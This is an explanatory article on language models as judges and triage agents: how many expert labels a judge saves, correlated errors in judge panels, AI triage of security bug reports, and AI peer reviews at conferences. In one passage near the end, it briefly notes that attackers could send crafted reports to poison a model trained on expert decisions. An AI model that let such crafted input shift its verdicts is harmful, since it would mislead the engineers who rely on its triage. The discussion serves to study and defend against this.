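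On these assumptions, the agent missed about a quarter of the valid reports, and rejecting every report would have given 73% agreement. Its accuracy on new reports may be lower, because Elastic tuned the agent's rules on a history of over 3,300 reports that probably includes these 764. These error rates would be too high for closing reports automatically, but at Elastic an engineer makes the final decision on every report.

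### How many expert labels a judge can save

When an evaluation needs only an average, such as the share of a new model's answers that are correct, using a model as a judge can reduce the number of expert labels required. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the reduction is at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

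One method has a model judge score many answers and experts label a few of them. If the judge passes 80% of all the answers, but the experts' pass rate is six percentage points higher than the judge's on the answers both marked, the corrected estimate of the overall pass rate is 86%.

The judge's own average is almost exact because it covers so many answers. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on only *n* expert labels. If *r* is the (Pearson) correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', the judge's scores account for a share r² of the variation in the experts' scores. With the best weighting of the judge's scores, only the remaining share, 1 − r², contributes uncertainty, so *n* labels do the work of

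n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation between judge and expert | 100 labels do the work of |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 110 |
| 0.55 | 143 |
| 0.71 | about 200 |
| 0.90 | 526 |
| 0.96 | about 1,280 |

Qwen2.5's ratings of news summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, so using a judge like that reduces the number of expert labels needed by about 30%. The models that marked security reports against experts' checkpoints reached a correlation of 0.96, which would reduce the number by over 90%.

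Saving more than half of the labels requires a correlation above about 0.71, which a judge no better than the evaluated model can't reach. For example, suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. If it finds all ten wrong answers, its ten mistakes are all false alarms. If it finds only six, it has missed four, so the other six mistakes are false alarms. Either way, half of the answers it marks wrong are right. Even when the judge finds all ten, r² is only 0.44, and 100 labels with the judge are as useful as 180 without it.

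Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on two benchmarks. With right-or-wrong scores, judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The gain was often far smaller.

Without correction, a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. If a new model fixes mistakes that the judge also makes, the judge marks the fixes as errors, and the better model gets a lower score. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking is guaranteed to be right only when two models are more than 30 points apart.

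The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the work. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, 100 labels combined with its verdicts could in principle give averages as accurate as up to 800 labels alone. Giving the judge a reference answer might make it that accurate. But more accurate averages don't make individual verdicts more reliable, and an author whose paper is rejected cares about the verdict on that paper.

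### Adding more judges, reasoning and discussion

Using a panel of judges seems like an obvious way to reduce mistakes. Each judge's error has a part that it shares with the other judges and a part of its own. When *k* judges' scores are averaged, their own errors tend to cancel out, but the shared error stays. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *c*, the error variance of the average is

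σ² [c + (1 − c)/k]

Suppose a panel averages the scores of k model judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, where c is positive. The variance of the panel's error can't fall below cσ², however many judges join. The panel is as precise as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. If every judge prefers long, tidy answers, the panel will still choose a beginner's long, tidy password advice over an expert's shorter, less tidy advice.

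*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap. On 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from or contradicts another, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel.

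This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge, and a real user wouldn't have those answers. The correct answers were the majority view of 100 ordinary annotators, so some of the "shared errors" may come from the models interpreting "contradiction" more broadly than most people do.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, a panel of 21 model judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt.

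Asking a single judge to reason for longer may not help much either. Tseng and colleagues tested this in their study of models as expert labellers. The table shows how often the models matched the experts' labels on 1,000 texts.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reviewing its own draft | Majority of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.9% |
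| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.3% | 63.6% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.2% | 62.6% | – | – |

The extra reasoning probably did little harm, since differences of a point or two on 1,000 texts could be due to chance, but there's no sign that it helped. Models trained to reason at length did only slightly better, and most of their gains weren't statistically significant. Accuracy varied far more between tasks. With direct answers, the four models scored 43% to 47% on one set of legal texts and 83.5% to 86.5% on another, so a good result on one legal task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

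Tseng and colleagues had three models exchange labels and reasons for up to two rounds, which worked better than a simple vote on their initial labels. But the models sometimes settled on a wrong label even when one of them had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often, but not always for the better. By the end, the models agreed on almost every text, including some they had all labelled wrongly. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the models are right.

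These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The study also had no new human annotators, so it doesn't show how often another expert would have matched the labels.

### Reports of security flaws

The largest deployment described here is at HackerOne, the platform that hosts Elastic's bug bounty programme. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that AI agents now process close to half of all reports submitted to HackerOne. The agents close clear cases, such as spam, duplicates and reports that don't describe a real vulnerability, and leave the complex ones to people. HackerOne expanded their use gradually, after they had been more accurate than its baseline. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on the clear cases, but gives no figures.

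If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews the report. This is a sensible safeguard because someone who has found a real flaw has a good reason to object. It works less well if people who send worthless reports also object whenever their reports are closed.

A judge that saves time by rejecting whatever looks machine-written will also reject some competent work. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that the share of reports whose authors said they had used AI rose from 16% in the first week of tracking to about 66%. A software maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland receives 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all written by AI. He or she finds that some have a competent researcher behind them and others don't.

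Many flaws found by models are real. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Security experts, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. The model was therefore much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

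Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in an earlier check of 198 reports, its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating about 90% of the time. The two checks used different measures and perhaps covered different kinds of flaws, but the later, larger one gives less reason to trust the model's severity ratings.

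Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of these (6,376) and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed as real. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. The 94.2% figure does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

### Conferences that tried AI reviews

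AAAI-26 gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, including checks of its evaluation and technical correctness, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewer.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a five-point scale. Across 5,834 responses, AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where AI reviews averaged 0.67 points higher. But respondents also found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

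These ratings may overstate the quality of the AI reviews. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews also couldn't lower a paper's score, so authors had less reason to resent them, and authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did.

Among committee members, 46.6% thought the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed points a human would have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These results support adding an AI reviewer, but they don't show that a conference could remove a human reviewer, because nobody tested whether the AI could decide which papers to accept.

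Other conferences have been more cautious. ICLR 2025 used AI to give reviewers feedback, and 27% of those who received it updated their reviews, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. ICML 2026 flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. In a survey of ICLR 2025 reviewers, 56% did not support official AI reviews.

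### Which remedies work

*Reference answers* help most when the right answer is already known. An expert's reference answer made GPT-4o much better at judging answers to finance questions that it couldn't answer itself. But a triage team usually doesn't know whether a reported flaw is real. The closest substitute for a reference answer is to test the claim. For some reports, Elastic's agent sets up a copy of the product and tries the attack, which costs between $0.80 and $4.90. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. A successful attack is much better evidence than a judge's opinion, though a failed attempt isn't always conclusive.

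*Expert-written criteria* can supply knowledge that a general model lacks. For example, some of Elastic's features fetch data from other servers by design, so this behavior is a vulnerability only if an attacker can bypass a security control. Five rounds of adding such rules raised the agent's agreement with engineers on the 300 sample reports from 75% to 84%. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu of Splunk, another software company, similarly argues that a general model can't triage reports reliably until someone teaches it the product.

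Writing criteria takes expert time, and more criteria aren't always better. Elastic found that new rules could make the model give less weight to old ones. Elastic's full history of reports also revealed problems that didn't show up in the sample of 300, such as too much scepticism about one common type of web attack.

*Training on expert decisions* is attractive when an organisation already has thousands of them. It greatly improved the models that marked exams and sorted management research by journal tier. But a model can also learn the experts' biases, such as rating code lower when they think a junior developer wrote it, and its standards can become outdated. In security, attackers could also send reports designed to change what the model accepts. Partly for this reason, Elastic doesn't yet feed the outcomes of new reports back into its rules automatically.

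*Sending disputed cases to people* works if disagreement between judges is a good warning sign. Elastic has a second AI reviewer assess each report before it sees the first reviewer's analysis. If the second reviewer fundamentally disagrees with the first, the process stops and an engineer takes over. Both reviewers are based on Claude, though, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those. If people answered the other 681 correctly, the panel's errors would fall from 280 to 29, but people would still have to answer over two-thirds of the questions. Experts wouldn't get them all right, since the texts that divide models often divide specialists too.

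*Regular blind checks* can find mistakes that all the judges make. Experts review a random sample of the work, including work that the model rejected, without seeing the model's verdict, because it could influence theirs. Elastic's engineers read the agent's analysis before they decide, so their agreement with it could overstate its accuracy.

The sample also has to be large enough. If experts recheck 100 rejected reports and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 30 valid reports in every 1,000 rejected. Checks have to continue after the first good result, because the mix of reports and the models that write and judge them change.
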